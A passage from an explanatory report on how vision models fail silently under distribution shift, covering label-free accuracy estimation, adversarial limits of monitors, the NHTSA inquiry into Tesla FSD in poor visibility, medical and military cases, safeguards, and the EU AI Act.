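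Correcting a method with labelled images from other kinds of shift doesn't fully solve this problem. When Garg and colleagues did this with a related confidence-based method, its average error on new varieties of living things fell from 24.4 to 13.3 points. The threshold method's error in the same comparison was 10.2 points without any correction.

They also studied a simple artificial task with one reliable feature and one misleading one, like the cow's body and the grass. They proved that the estimate is accurate if the only change is how often the misleading feature goes with the label, for example because more cows stand on beaches. But if the clearest examples of the reliable feature disappear, as when cows stop coming close to the camera, the method can overestimate accuracy, and the operator could miss that the model is getting worse.

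### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Another source of information is how often different models give the same answer, which software can count without labels. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, studied hundreds of neural networks on more than 20 kinds of shift. They found that when networks show "accuracy on the line", the straight-line pattern described earlier, agreement between pairs of them usually follows nearly the same line. This suggests a way to find the line without labelling any new images:

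1. Measure the accuracy of several networks on labelled images from the original source.
2. For each pair of networks, count how often they agree on those images and how often they agree on the new ones.
3. Plot the two figures for each pair and fit a straight line.
4. If the points lie close to the line, use it to convert a network's known accuracy into an estimate for the new images.

A standard formula, the probit transform, first stretches the percentage scale near 0% and 100%, which makes the points fit a line better.

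For a network that is right on 95% of clear CIFAR-10 images, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy under simulated fog. The line fitted to the networks' true accuracies predicts 87.4%. Baek and colleagues report an average error of at most 2 percentage points where the pattern holds.

The pattern doesn't always hold. The table shows R², a measure of fit that is 1 when every point lies on the line:

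| Images | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 0.995 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Camera-trap pictures | 0.738 | 0.424 |
| Cancer tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 |

Networks with the same accuracy on familiar tissue images varied widely in accuracy on the new ones, so no line could have predicted it. Agreement between the networks was just as scattered, which an engineer could have seen without labels. That warning is an advantage over the confidence threshold, which returns an estimate whether or not its assumption holds.

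The check relies on an observed regularity, and the proof by Garg and colleagues still applies to it. If every network has learned to rely on grass to recognize cows, they may all label a cow on a beach as a sea lion, which would produce high agreement but low accuracy. Baek and colleagues found the close match between the two lines only for neural networks, not for older kinds of classifier, and they know of no obvious reason why it should exist.

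The method also needs several networks for the same task. Baek and colleagues used at least 150 for most shifts and 50 for one. A laboratory can train that many, but a hospital that bought one program usually can't.

### Has accuracy fallen too far?

An operator may not need an exact estimate, only a warning if accuracy has fallen by more than an acceptable amount. Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, designed a test for this question:

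1. Run the model on labelled images from the original source and record 12 signals for each, such as its highest confidence, the gap between its top two classes and the entropy of its percentages.
2. Use these images to fit a formula that turns the signals into a probability that the model's answer is right.
3. Apply the formula to a separate set of test images and to the new images. The average probability in each set is the estimated accuracy.
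4. Test whether the estimate for the new images is lower by more than a margin the operator has chosen, such as 5 points.

A drift test assumes that nothing has changed until the data show otherwise, so it tends to raise no alarm when the sample is small. The suitability filter instead assumes that accuracy has fallen too far, and returns "suitable" only if the data are strong enough to reject this. With too few images, it returns "inconclusive".

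Pouget and colleagues tested the filter with a margin of zero and a 5% limit on wrongly declaring a model suitable. On shifted satellite images, 91.9% of the filter's decisions were correct, and it wrongly declared the model suitable in 1.8% of the cases where accuracy had fallen. On shifted microscope images of cells, the figures were 97.5% and 3.1%.

In the satellite tests, the filter never returned "suitable" when accuracy had fallen by more than 3 points, but it sometimes did after smaller losses. It often failed to return "suitable" when accuracy had risen by up to 3 points, and returned it every time only when the gain exceeded 6 points. An operator can make the filter less cautious by setting a wider margin, which means accepting a larger loss.

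The number of tests on satellite images, nearly 29,000, makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Pouget and colleagues produced them by combining three trained models and 46 groups of images in many ways. A new kind of shift could cause errors that did not appear in any of these groups.

The filter's main assumption is that its formula estimates accuracy about as well on the new images as on the old ones. Suppose a model is right on 90% of test images and the filter's estimate is also 90%. At a new clinic, the estimate is 86% but the true accuracy is 80%. If the filter allows a drop of 5 points and has enough images, it returns "suitable" because 86% is above the 85% cutoff, even though accuracy has fallen by 10 points.

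Pouget and colleagues propose a correction for this:

corrected margin = margin + overestimate on test images − overestimate on new images

In the example, the corrected margin is 5 + 0 − 6 = −1 point. The estimate for the new clinic would have to be at least 91%, so the filter no longer returns "suitable". But the operator must label some of the new clinic's images to calculate the 6-point overestimate. Without those labels, the guarantee on wrong approvals no longer holds. Pouget and colleagues did not apply the correction in their main experiments, so the good results there depended on how well the formula happened to transfer.

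The filter is not meant for label shift, such as a sudden rise in the share of patients with cancer. It also evaluates only average accuracy. Pouget and colleagues say it doesn't address safety-critical uses where the model must perform well on every case.

### Why deliberate changes are harder to detect

All these methods work best when a change affects many images and nobody is trying to hide it. An attacker may need to alter only one image. In a batch of 1,000, one image can move the spread of confidence scores by at most 0.1 points, but the alarm threshold in Sun and Lampert's test is 5.1 points.

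Drift tests can detect simple attacks on many images. Rabanser and colleagues used Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step method to alter 10%, 50% or all of the images in a sample. Their test raised an alarm in 43% of runs with 100 images and 90% with 10,000. But that attack was designed only to fool the classifier, and Rabanser and colleagues say they don't offer their test as a defence against worst-case attacks.

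An attacker who knows about the monitor can search for a change that makes the model mislabel an image while keeping the monitor's signals in their normal range. With thousands of pixel values to adjust, an attacker can often produce the wrong label in many ways, and some of them may also go undetected. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that any test based on confidence scores will fail if an attacker can keep those scores unchanged. Pouget and colleagues assume that nobody is manipulating the images to get past their filter.

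A detector that looks for traces of tampering in each image, instead of using the model's confidence, faces a more basic difficulty. If it worked against every small change, it could be turned into a classifier that resists small changes, which researchers have found very hard to build. Suppose a classifier and a detector together handle a photograph perfectly up to a limit of 16/255. This means that they accept the original and label it correctly, and that they either reject or correctly label every version in which no pixel value has moved by more than 16 steps. An engineer could then build a classifier that resists changes of up to 8 steps:

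1. Take an image that an attacker may have altered by up to 8 steps per value.
2. Search all the images within 8 steps of it for one that the detector accepts.
3. Return the classifier's label for that image.

The search always succeeds, because the original photograph is within 8 steps and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but that image is at most 8 + 8 = 16 steps from the original. Since the detector accepted it, its label must be correct.

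If a detector and classifier could do this for 90% of CIFAR-10 photographs, the new classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 90% at a limit of 8/255. The best model on RobustBench in April 2026 had 73.71%. A claim of near-perfect detection at 16/255, twice that limit, would therefore also imply a large advance in robust classification, and it deserves the same suspicion as the defences that Athalye and colleagues defeated.

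The argument has a gap because the search in its second step could take far too long to run. A fast detector might therefore exist even if no fast classifier is equally robust.

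## What has happened in driving, defence and medicine?

The best-documented failures come from driving. The US road-safety regulator is investigating nine crashes in which Tesla's driver-assistance software encountered glare, fog or dust and, according to the regulator, warned the driver too late or not at all. For military systems, there is little public evidence beyond news reports. In Thai eye clinics, a screening program rejected poor photographs, so the staff could see that it had failed, but the rejections caused other problems.

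### Nine crashes in poor visibility

Full Self-Driving (FSD) is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a Tesla while the driver supervises. It uses only cameras to detect the road. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into FSD in October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. In one, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, an article on CarComplaints.com.

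By the time NHTSA finished this stage of the inquiry, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, as it reports in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). On the same day, it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. This figure counts vehicles that have the software, whether or not it has failed in them.

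| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins to switch from cameras and radar to cameras alone |
| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla files its report of the fatal crash |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins work on an update to the software that detects poor visibility |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens its inquiry |
| April 2025 | Tesla says it has a remedy for glare |
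| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades the inquiry |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 requests for information |

An engineering analysis is the last step before NHTSA either closes a case or pushes for a recall, according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026). NHTSA refers to an "alleged defect" in its documents and does not conclude in any of them that the cars have one.

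### Software that checks the cameras

When Tesla began to phase out radar, it added what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which it sent to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to detect when camera visibility becomes too poor and warn the driver. Like the monitors described earlier, it has to do this without a correct record of what is on the road to compare against.

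The questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the letter of 2 July, give an idea of the steps involved:

1. Something that obscures the view, such as a bank of fog, appears ahead.
2. The software recognises that visibility is reduced.
3. It alerts the driver.
4. It either keeps driving or disengages and hands control to the driver.

The agency asked Tesla how much time passes between these steps and which conditions the software cannot recognise at all. It excluded conditions that the car can deal with by itself, such as ordinary rain, using wipers, and darkness, using headlights.

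In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. The agency found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

When a model misses a vehicle, nothing in its output shows the mistake, so a warning about the cameras may be the only sign that something is wrong. But the glare that hides the vehicle can also cause errors in the program that should give the warning. NHTSA asked how many of the training images for two parts of that program, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker", showed fog, glare or airborne dust. At least part of the program therefore seems to be a trained vision model, which could have trouble with unfamiliar images like any other.

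An alert just before a crash is nearly useless. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 29 metres per second. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, slowing by 7 metres per second every second, the calculation is:

- distance covered before braking: 29 × 1.5 ≈ 44 metres
- distance covered while braking: 29² / (2 × 7) ≈ 60 metres
- total: about 104 metres, or 3.6 seconds of driving at the original speed

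A driver with one second's warning of a stationary car would hit it before touching the brake. A driver who has been looking elsewhere needs even longer to react.

In fog, the system has to warn the driver before any obstacle is in view. If the driver can see only 50 metres ahead, the same formula gives a safe speed of about 40 miles per hour. A system that gives a warning only after detecting a stopped car through the fog has already let the driver exceed that speed.

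### What the driver knew

NHTSA writes that the drivers in the nine crashes "may have been unaware" that their cars were in conditions that impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for stepping in. The letter doesn't describe what any driver saw or did.

A driver who sees fog or a low sun does not necessarily know how they affect the software. A person behind a sun visor may still see the road well when the camera does not, and FSD may have handled the last ten patches of fog without trouble. The driver needs to know whether FSD can handle the current patch.

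Tesla weakened one of its warnings to drivers in 2024, when an update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, so that only a driver looking at the screen could notice it. In its letter, the agency asked Tesla for its reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and take over. The change can't have contributed to the fatal crash, which happened the year before, and the letter doesn't link it to any of the other crashes.

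The agency also asked how many poor-visibility alerts each car had produced before its crash, and of what type. One type on its list is "Non-Driver Facing". If the software recorded such an alert and the driver saw nothing, the failure was silent only for the driver.

NHTSA asked Tesla whether each of 15 public statements by the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, implied more capability than FSD has. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", replying to a post with a video about FSD's problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight. A driver who believed these statements would have little reason to take over when visibility got worse.

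### Fewer false alarms, more missed ones

NHTSA also asked about changes made since April 2023 to reduce false detections of poor visibility, which caused unnecessary braking and slowing. Carmakers have good reasons to make such changes, because sudden braking on a clear road can cause a rear-end crash, and drivers who get too many false alarms stop paying attention to them.

The difficulty is that a program that raises fewer false alarms may also miss more real problems. Suppose a monitor gives each stretch of road a score for how poor the visibility looks, and alerts the driver when the score passes a threshold. Of 1,000 stretches, 50 really are too obscured for the cameras. These made-up figures show what could happen when engineers raise the threshold:

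| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts on obscured stretches | 45 | 35 |
| Alerts on clear stretches | 95 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 32% | 78% |
| Obscured stretches without an alert | 5 | 15 |

The system seems much better to the driver after the change because it interrupts less often and most of its alerts are now justified. But it also fails to warn of three times as many dangerous stretches, which the driver notices only when something goes wrong.

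The letter doesn't establish that Tesla made this trade-off. The agency asked for the number of correct alerts, false alarms and missed cases for each update, and for any trade-offs Tesla had observed. Those numbers would show whether false alarms fell because the detector improved, which can also reduce missed cases, or only because Tesla raised the threshold.

### Tesla's side

Tesla mainly argues that FSD does not replace the driver. Newsday reports that the company has told regulators and courts that it has repeatedly warned drivers that the system can't drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times. Tesla also instructs drivers in its manuals to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive.

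If every driver did this, a missing alert would matter less because they would already be watching the road, but people tend to rely on automated output, as the radiologists in the mammography experiment did, and a system that nearly always drives well gives them little reason to keep checking it. Tanya Topka, who directs the agency's defects office, e-mailed Tesla about a feature that might encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on. Topka wrote that it could lead drivers to rely on the system too much, and asked how Tesla reconciled the feature with the manuals.

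Both positions can be partly right, because a driver may be legally responsible for a crash and still have had too little information to prevent it. The inquiry is about what information the driver had.

Tesla also points to its update of the detection software. By its own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. This is weak evidence in the company's favour, because Tesla did not claim that the update would have prevented those three crashes, and the update apparently would have made no difference in the other six. Nine crashes are also too few for a general estimate. Even if they were a random sample of all such crashes, the update could affect anywhere from about 7% to 70% of the total.

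NHTSA says the available data raise concerns about both the original software and the updated version. When it upgraded the inquiry, it did not yet know when Tesla had sent out the update or which cars had it. It also planned to analyse six more recent incidents that may be related.

Tesla said on an earnings call in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the loss of camera performance that glare causes. NHTSA has asked for a technical description and test results.

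The name suggests that the software works with the camera's raw light measurements instead of a finished picture, which could help in some cases. Suppose a sensor measures light on a scale from 0 to 4,095, and a white truck reads 3,000 against a bright sky at 3,900. If the camera's processing turns everything above 2,500 into the whitest possible pixel value, 255, the edge of the truck disappears from the picture but remains in the raw measurements. But if the sun is so bright that both readings reach the sensor's maximum of 4,095, the raw measurements are identical too, and no software can tell the truck from the sky.

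Fog and dust scatter or block light before it reaches the camera, so even a perfect fix for glare would not remove the need for a reliable warning in those conditions.

### Would radar have helped?

Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echoes from objects ahead. Fog, dust and glare affect it much less than they affect a camera, so a car with both sensors can compare them. If the radar detects something solid 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, one of the two must be wrong, and the software can slow the car or alert the driver. If a car has only cameras, its software has to detect the problem from the degraded images themselves.

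Tesla removed the front radar in May 2021, according to Electrek. It also switched off the radar in older cars that had it. Musk said at the time that vision had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio, meaning it added more confusion than information, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

This argument has some basis. Simple radars have trouble distinguishing a stopped car from an overhead sign or a metal plate in the road, so they can cause false alarms. When radar and camera readings conflict, the software also needs a rule for which reading to use, and a poor rule can make the combination worse than a good camera system. But in private messages to the Electrek writer, Musk granted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", though he said no such radar existed at the time.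 The writer disputes this and says that high-resolution radar is now widely available.

Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us" during the earlier stage of the inquiry. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras alone, and has asked for related messages, reports and test records. The contents are not public. The Electrek author infers from the title that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss, but a title is very weak evidence for that.

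The agency also requested material that would be better evidence, such as the greatest distance at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear weather, fog, smoke and glare, and tests from before and after the move to cameras alone. Radar would plausibly have helped in some of the nine crashes, but until someone publishes such a comparison, nobody outside Tesla and the agency can say how many.

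### After the August deadline

Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer NHTSA's 24 requests. On 5 August it asked for six more weeks on eight of them, and NHTSA agreed the next day, moving the deadline for those eight to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026).

The eight requests include the most revealing ones: the "Radar Saves Us" material, the details of each crash, the photon-counting tests, the list of driver alerts and the changes made to reduce false alarms. They don't include the request about the yellow alert and the missing chime, so that answer was still due in August. The memo doesn't show what Tesla sent on either date.

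The inquiry had produced no recall by mid-October, when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described it as ongoing. That article mainly covers a 13 October crash in California, in which a Tesla entered a closed section of motorway and hit a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he was asleep with FSD switched on. The investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nothing so far links the crash to poor visibility.

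### Two reports from the US military

There is little public evidence on vision models in defence. Two news reports describe losses of accuracy like those in the laboratory studies, but neither is a published evaluation, so outside researchers can't rescore the images or check what counted as a correct detection.

In 2021, Defense One reported on a US Air Force test of a target-recognition program, which proved far less accurate than its users had believed. The Air Force could discover the error because the test was run on images whose contents were known.

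Project Maven is the Pentagon's programme for using AI to find objects such as vehicles in aerial and satellite images. In 2024, Bloomberg reported that its algorithms were less accurate in snow.

Analysts can see snow in a photograph. If their unit also knows how far the software's accuracy falls in snow, they can search those photographs themselves or give the software's results less weight. The average accuracy over all weather gives them no such guidance.

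Neither report shows that a vision model's mistake led to an attack on the wrong target, but this is weak reassurance because armed forces have good reason to keep such weaknesses secret. An opponent who knows that a model fails in certain conditions can move vehicles in those conditions. There is also no public record of these programs comparable to the one on Tesla, where a regulator can demand crash data and publish its questions.

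### A program that refused to answer

Clinics in Thailand tried a program that examines photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) studied its use there and reports that the program did not assess photographs whose quality was too poor.

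This behaviour helps avoid silent failure, because staff know immediately after a refusal that they have no result for the patient. Without the check, a patient with damaged eyes might have gone home with a healthy result.

When a model refuses to assess a photograph, the patient still needs a diagnosis. Someone has to take another photograph, ask a specialist to look at the first one or send the patient elsewhere. In a busy clinic, each of these takes time away from other patients. A patient who has to travel to a second appointment may not go, and then the refusal has the same effect as a missed diagnosis.

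The share of patients affected can be higher than the refusal rate. Suppose a program refuses 10% of photographs and each patient needs a photograph of each eye. If the refusals are independent, the chance that both photographs pass is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so 19% of patients have at least one missing result. If poor photographs always come in pairs, for example because the room is too bright, the figure is 10%. In real clinics it is probably between the two.

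A strict quality check can also reject photographs that a person could read or that the model would have classified correctly, since the images that look worst are not always the ones the model gets wrong. To find the right cut-off, engineers have to measure the model's errors against specialists' labels on photographs of different quality.

A quality check would not have caught the problem in the Scottish breast-screening study either, because the images were still good enough for the radiologists after the software upgrade.

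### Who could have seen the problem?

| Case | What changed | What signal existed | Who could have seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's FSD | Glare, fog or airborne dust reached the cameras | An alert that came just before the crash or not at all; records in the car | The driver, if the alert came in time; Tesla, from the records |
| Project Maven | Snow | Lower accuracy on images with known answers | The people who ran the comparison, but not an analyst who sees only marked images |
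| Scottish breast screening | The software of the X-ray machines | A jump in the monthly recall rate of each machine | Someone who compared the months, but not a radiologist reading one case |
| Thai eye clinics | Some photographs were too poor | A refusal | The staff, straight away |

The Thai clinics were the only place where the signal reliably reached the person dealing with the case in time to act. The program could give it because poor quality is visible in a single photograph. In the Scottish study, the signal appeared only in monthly figures.

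The driver has to learn within seconds that the cameras are failing, and the company has to learn over months how often this happens and in which conditions. Tesla is better placed than any single driver to see the pattern because it can collect records from many cars. But it told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing crashes uniformly. The agency believes that some crashes may therefore be missing from the count.

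Late reports also make the pattern harder to see. Tesla reported the fatal crash seven months after it happened. NHTSA says in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), which opened a separate audit, that it has identified numerous Tesla reports filed several months or more after the crashes.

The agency has asked Tesla how far its cars travel each month with FSD, with its other driver-assistance modes and with a person driving, because even a complete list of crashes would not show the risk per mile. It would also need to know how many of those miles were in fog, dust or glare, but a car that fails to detect these conditions can't reliably record them.

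## How can such models be used where errors are costly?

When errors have serious consequences, an operator can let a vision model act only on images it is very likely to get right and send the rest to a person. This fails when changes in the images cause errors without lowering the model's confidence, so the operator also needs safeguards that don't depend on confidence. European law will require makers of high-risk AI systems to deal with such problems, but most of the duties don't apply until December 2027 or August 2028.

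### When should the model act alone?

If the model acts alone, the expected cost is its chance of error multiplied by the cost of an error. If a person reviews the image instead, the cost is that of the review. The model should therefore act only when:

chance of error < cost of a review / cost of an error

If a review costs 10 and an error costs 1,000, skipping the review costs less on average only when the chance of error is below 1%. For a well-calibrated model, that means confidence above 99%.

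Suppose 10,000 images arrive each week and the model gives 8,000 of them more than 99% confidence. Normally, 99.5% of those 8,000 answers are right. A shift then lowers this share to 80% without changing the model's confidence.

| Weekly cost | A person reviews everything | Model acts on 8,000 normal images | Model acts on 8,000 shifted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 100,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
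| Errors | 0 | 40,000 | 1,600,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 60,000 | 1,620,000 |

After the shift, each image the model handles alone costs 200 on average, compared with 10 for a review. The threshold gives no protection because it relies on confidence scores that the shift has made misleading.

The operator saves 5 on each normal image the model handles alone and loses 190 on each shifted one, so there is a net saving only if fewer than about 2.6% of the images it handles alone are shifted.

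The table assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they get 2% of images wrong, their mistakes add an expected 20 to the review cost of 10, and the model may act without review when its chance of error is below 3%. The threshold also depends on the type of error. If a review costs 10, calling a malignant mole benign costs 1,000, and an unnecessary examination costs 50, the model needs 99% confidence to answer "benign" and 80% to answer "malignant".

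### Thresholds with a guarantee

Engineers can choose a threshold that comes with a statistical guarantee. *ShiftGuard* tested this on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 labelled images that had played no part in training:

1. For each possible threshold, count how many images the model would handle alone and how many of those it gets wrong.
2. Calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given those counts.
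3. Among the thresholds for which this rate is at most 5%, choose the one that lets the model handle the most images.

With the best score, the model classified 84.8% of 10,000 test images and got 2.05% of those wrong. The error rate was well below 5% because the method is designed to be cautious.

Confirming that the error rate is at most 1%, the limit in the cost example, takes much more data. If the model makes no errors on n images, the highest plausible error rate u follows from (1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so n must be about 300 for u to be 1%. *ShiftGuard* compared 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which makes a lucky result more likely. Correcting for this raises the requirement to about 870 images without an error.

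The guarantee covers the average error rate over many images, and it holds only if future images come from the same source as the labelled ones. *ShiftGuard* included no tests on shifted images.

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) write in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* that most research on abstention has made the same assumption. They proposed two confidence scores that worked better than existing ones on a mix of familiar and shifted images. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) still called such shifts a "critical yet underexplored challenge" for abstention.

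Abstention can still help under a shift, because a model may stay accurate on the images closest to its training data. But *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests with real-world shifts, notes that the share of images a model declines is hard to keep steady. If the model in the cost example started declining 6,000 images a week instead of 2,000, the reviewers would have three times as much work and might make more mistakes.

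### Limiting use to tested conditions

An operator can restrict a model to tested conditions, such as daylight or one type of scanner. This prevents known drops in accuracy, such as when military software is used in snow.

Such a limit works only if the system can recognise the conditions. Tesla's cars have to detect fog with the same cameras that the fog obscures. Information from outside the picture, such as the time of day, a weather report or the data stored with an image file, is more reliable. In the Scottish breast-screening study, the stored data included the software version of each X-ray machine. A program that rejected images from untested versions would have stopped at the first image after the upgrade.

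This safeguard misses any condition that nobody thought to list. It also takes a lot of testing, because conditions combine. Five kinds of weather, day or night, and three cameras make 30 combinations. At 300 labelled images for each, the operator needs 9,000 images. Testing the ten conditions one at a time would take only 3,000 images, but a model that works in rain and in darkness may still fail on a rainy night.

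The operator also loses the use of the model whenever conditions fall outside the limits, which may be when help is most welcome.

### Adding a different kind of sensor

A second sensor helps most if it fails in different conditions from the first. Suppose a camera system misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles and a radar misses 1 in 100. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss 1 in 100,000 obstacles. But if the radar misses a tenth of the obstacles that the camera misses, both will miss 1 in 10,000.

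A second camera or vision model adds less protection when it fails under the same conditions as the first. Fog obscures both cameras, and similar models make many of the same mistakes, as Alcorn and colleagues found when they tested networks on objects in unusual poses.

The second sensor also has to measure something that matters for the decision. Radar can detect a solid object but can't tell whether a traffic light is red. A clinic could add an ultrasound scan to an X-ray, but doing this for every patient is expensive. If the clinic adds the scan only when the first result looks doubtful, it will miss errors the model makes with high confidence.

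A second sensor adds to the hardware cost and causes extra false alarms. If a car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both report one, it has fewer false alarms but ignores every obstacle that either sensor misses, about 11 in 1,000 in this example. Musk gave a similar reason for removing Tesla's radar.

### Labelling a sample that favours rare settings

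An operator can have experts label a random sample of images every week and compare their labels with the model's. A random sample contains few images from rare settings, so the operator should include extra images from those settings.

Suppose 95% of a camera's pictures show daylight and 5% show night. A random sample of 200 would contain about 10 night pictures. If the model is wrong on 20% of night pictures, the estimate of that error rate would have a margin of error of about 25 percentage points. Sampling 100 pictures from each setting instead would reduce the margin to about 8 points. If the error rate in daylight is 5%, the margin there would rise only from about 3 points to about 4.

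To calculate the overall error rate, the operator has to weight each setting by its true share:

0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%

Without the weights, the result would be 12.5%, more than twice the true figure.

The sample must include images that the model accepted with high confidence and images in which it found nothing, because silent failures occur among them. The experts should label the images before they see the model's answers, or they may repeat its mistakes.

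In the cost example, labelling 20 of the images that the model handled alone costs 200. If a shift has lowered accuracy on such images to 80%, the sample contains two or more errors 93% of the time, compared with less than 1% before the shift. If the operator checks only weekly, the shift may cost an extra 1.5 million before anyone finds it. Checking 20 images every day would cost 1,400 a week and could cut that loss to about a seventh. Drift tests, which need no labels, could show when a larger sample is worthwhile.

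Sampling misses problems in settings that nobody records and errors that the experts also make. It is also slow when the right answer takes years to emerge, as in breast screening. A sample will almost never include the one image that an attacker has altered.

### Testing on local images

A test on local images can reveal some problems before the model affects anyone. With the manufacturer's original threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women in the Scottish study. At that rate, a test on 300 local women would have produced about 143 recalls, compared with about 15 by human readers, so testers could have seen that something was wrong without knowing which women had cancer.

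Missed cancers are much harder to test for. If 8 in 1,000 women have cancer, a local test of 1,000 women includes about eight cancers. Even if the program finds all eight, it could be missing up to 31% of cancers in the long run. The hospital can add stored images of known cancers to the test, but after a software upgrade those images no longer match new images.

There may be a better method for upgrades. If the hospital has kept the raw measurements from the X-ray detector, it can process the same scans with the old and new software and compare the model's scores. Because the women are the same in both sets, a difference in scores can't mean that more of them have cancer. Ordinary drift tests can't rule that out. The comparison needs no labels, but it would not show which set of scores is more accurate.

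Local tests delay upgrades, including urgent security fixes. They also depend on someone telling the hospital about a change, and they miss gradual changes such as sensor wear.

The safeguards therefore catch different failures:

| | Fog on the road | Upgrade of a scanner's software | Invisible change to one image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Only if the system recognises the fog | Yes, if the program checks the version | No |
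| Second kind of sensor | Often, with radar | Not if the new images only raise or lower the scores | Possibly, if the attacker can't alter both inputs |
| Labelled sample | Afterwards, if it includes foggy scenes | Within days or weeks for false alarms, later for missed cancers | Almost never |
| Local testing | Only if the tests include fog | Yes, before use | No |

Adversarial training makes a model more resistant to invisible changes, but usually at the cost of more errors on ordinary images.

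### Is a better average than a person's good enough?

A model with known weaknesses can still be better than the alternative, often a person who also makes mistakes. Some of the medical studies support this. Mia and Google's system both found more cancers than the first human reader on stored mammograms, although Mia would also have recalled more than twice as many women. Pathologists in the lung trial were more accurate with AI than without it.

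The opposite view is that high average accuracy proves little if nobody knows where the model performs poorly. Sun and Lampert's warning about using models outside the expected conditions supports this view. Pouget and colleagues say their suitability filter, which checks average accuracy, doesn't address safety-critical uses.

It matters whether a model's weak spot is known. Suppose a person is right on 90% of all images, while a model is right on 96% of ordinary images but only 50% of night images.

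| Share of night images | Accuracy of the model alone | Accuracy if the person handles the night images |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.7% | 95.7% |
| 13% | 90.0% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 86.8% | 94.8% |

An operator who knows that the model does poorly on night images can give those to the person and get better results than the model or the person would alone. Without that knowledge, the operator may test the model in summer, see that it beats the person by almost four points, and use it through a winter in which it does worse.

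The mammography results are weaker evidence for relying on averages than they seem. Mia performed well only after researchers had found its weaknesses and corrected its threshold, and Google's system needed a similar correction at new sites.

Average error rates also don't show who is affected by the errors. If a widely sold model fails on images from one type of scanner, it repeatedly puts patients at risk in every hospital that uses it with that scanner. Different doctors' errors usually vary more. But people also have weaknesses that nobody has measured, so refusing to use a model doesn't remove unknown risks.

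Engineers can sometimes reduce the problem in advance. If a new setting contains only a subgroup of the cases in the old images, such as one age group of patients, a method called multicalibration can make the estimated chance of error accurate for each subgroup, according to Pouget and colleagues. The method doesn't help with settings missing from the old images.

Average accuracy is a reasonable basis for using a model when the mix of images is stable and someone regularly measures accuracy in each important setting. Without those measurements, the average describes only performance on the mix of images in the test.

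### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets special duties for high-risk AI systems. These include certain uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and some systems in products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. Three articles bear directly on silent failure:

- **Accuracy and robustness:** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, a high-risk system must be accurate and robust to an "appropriate" level and perform consistently throughout its life. Its instructions must give its accuracy. It must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from its surroundings, and backup or fail-safe plans are one permitted way to achieve this. Where appropriate, its protections must include measures against adversarial examples.
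- **Human oversight:** Under *Article 14*, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, override the output and stop the system safely. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing and border control.
- **Monitoring in use:** Under *Article 72*, the provider, usually the company that developed the system, must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on how to plan this.

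*Article 26* also requires organisations that use a system to follow its instructions, monitor it, manage the input data and keep logs for at least six months.

None of these articles sets a minimum accuracy, lists the shifts that a provider must test or requires experts to label a sample. Article 15 instead requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with the robustness rules in Article 15.

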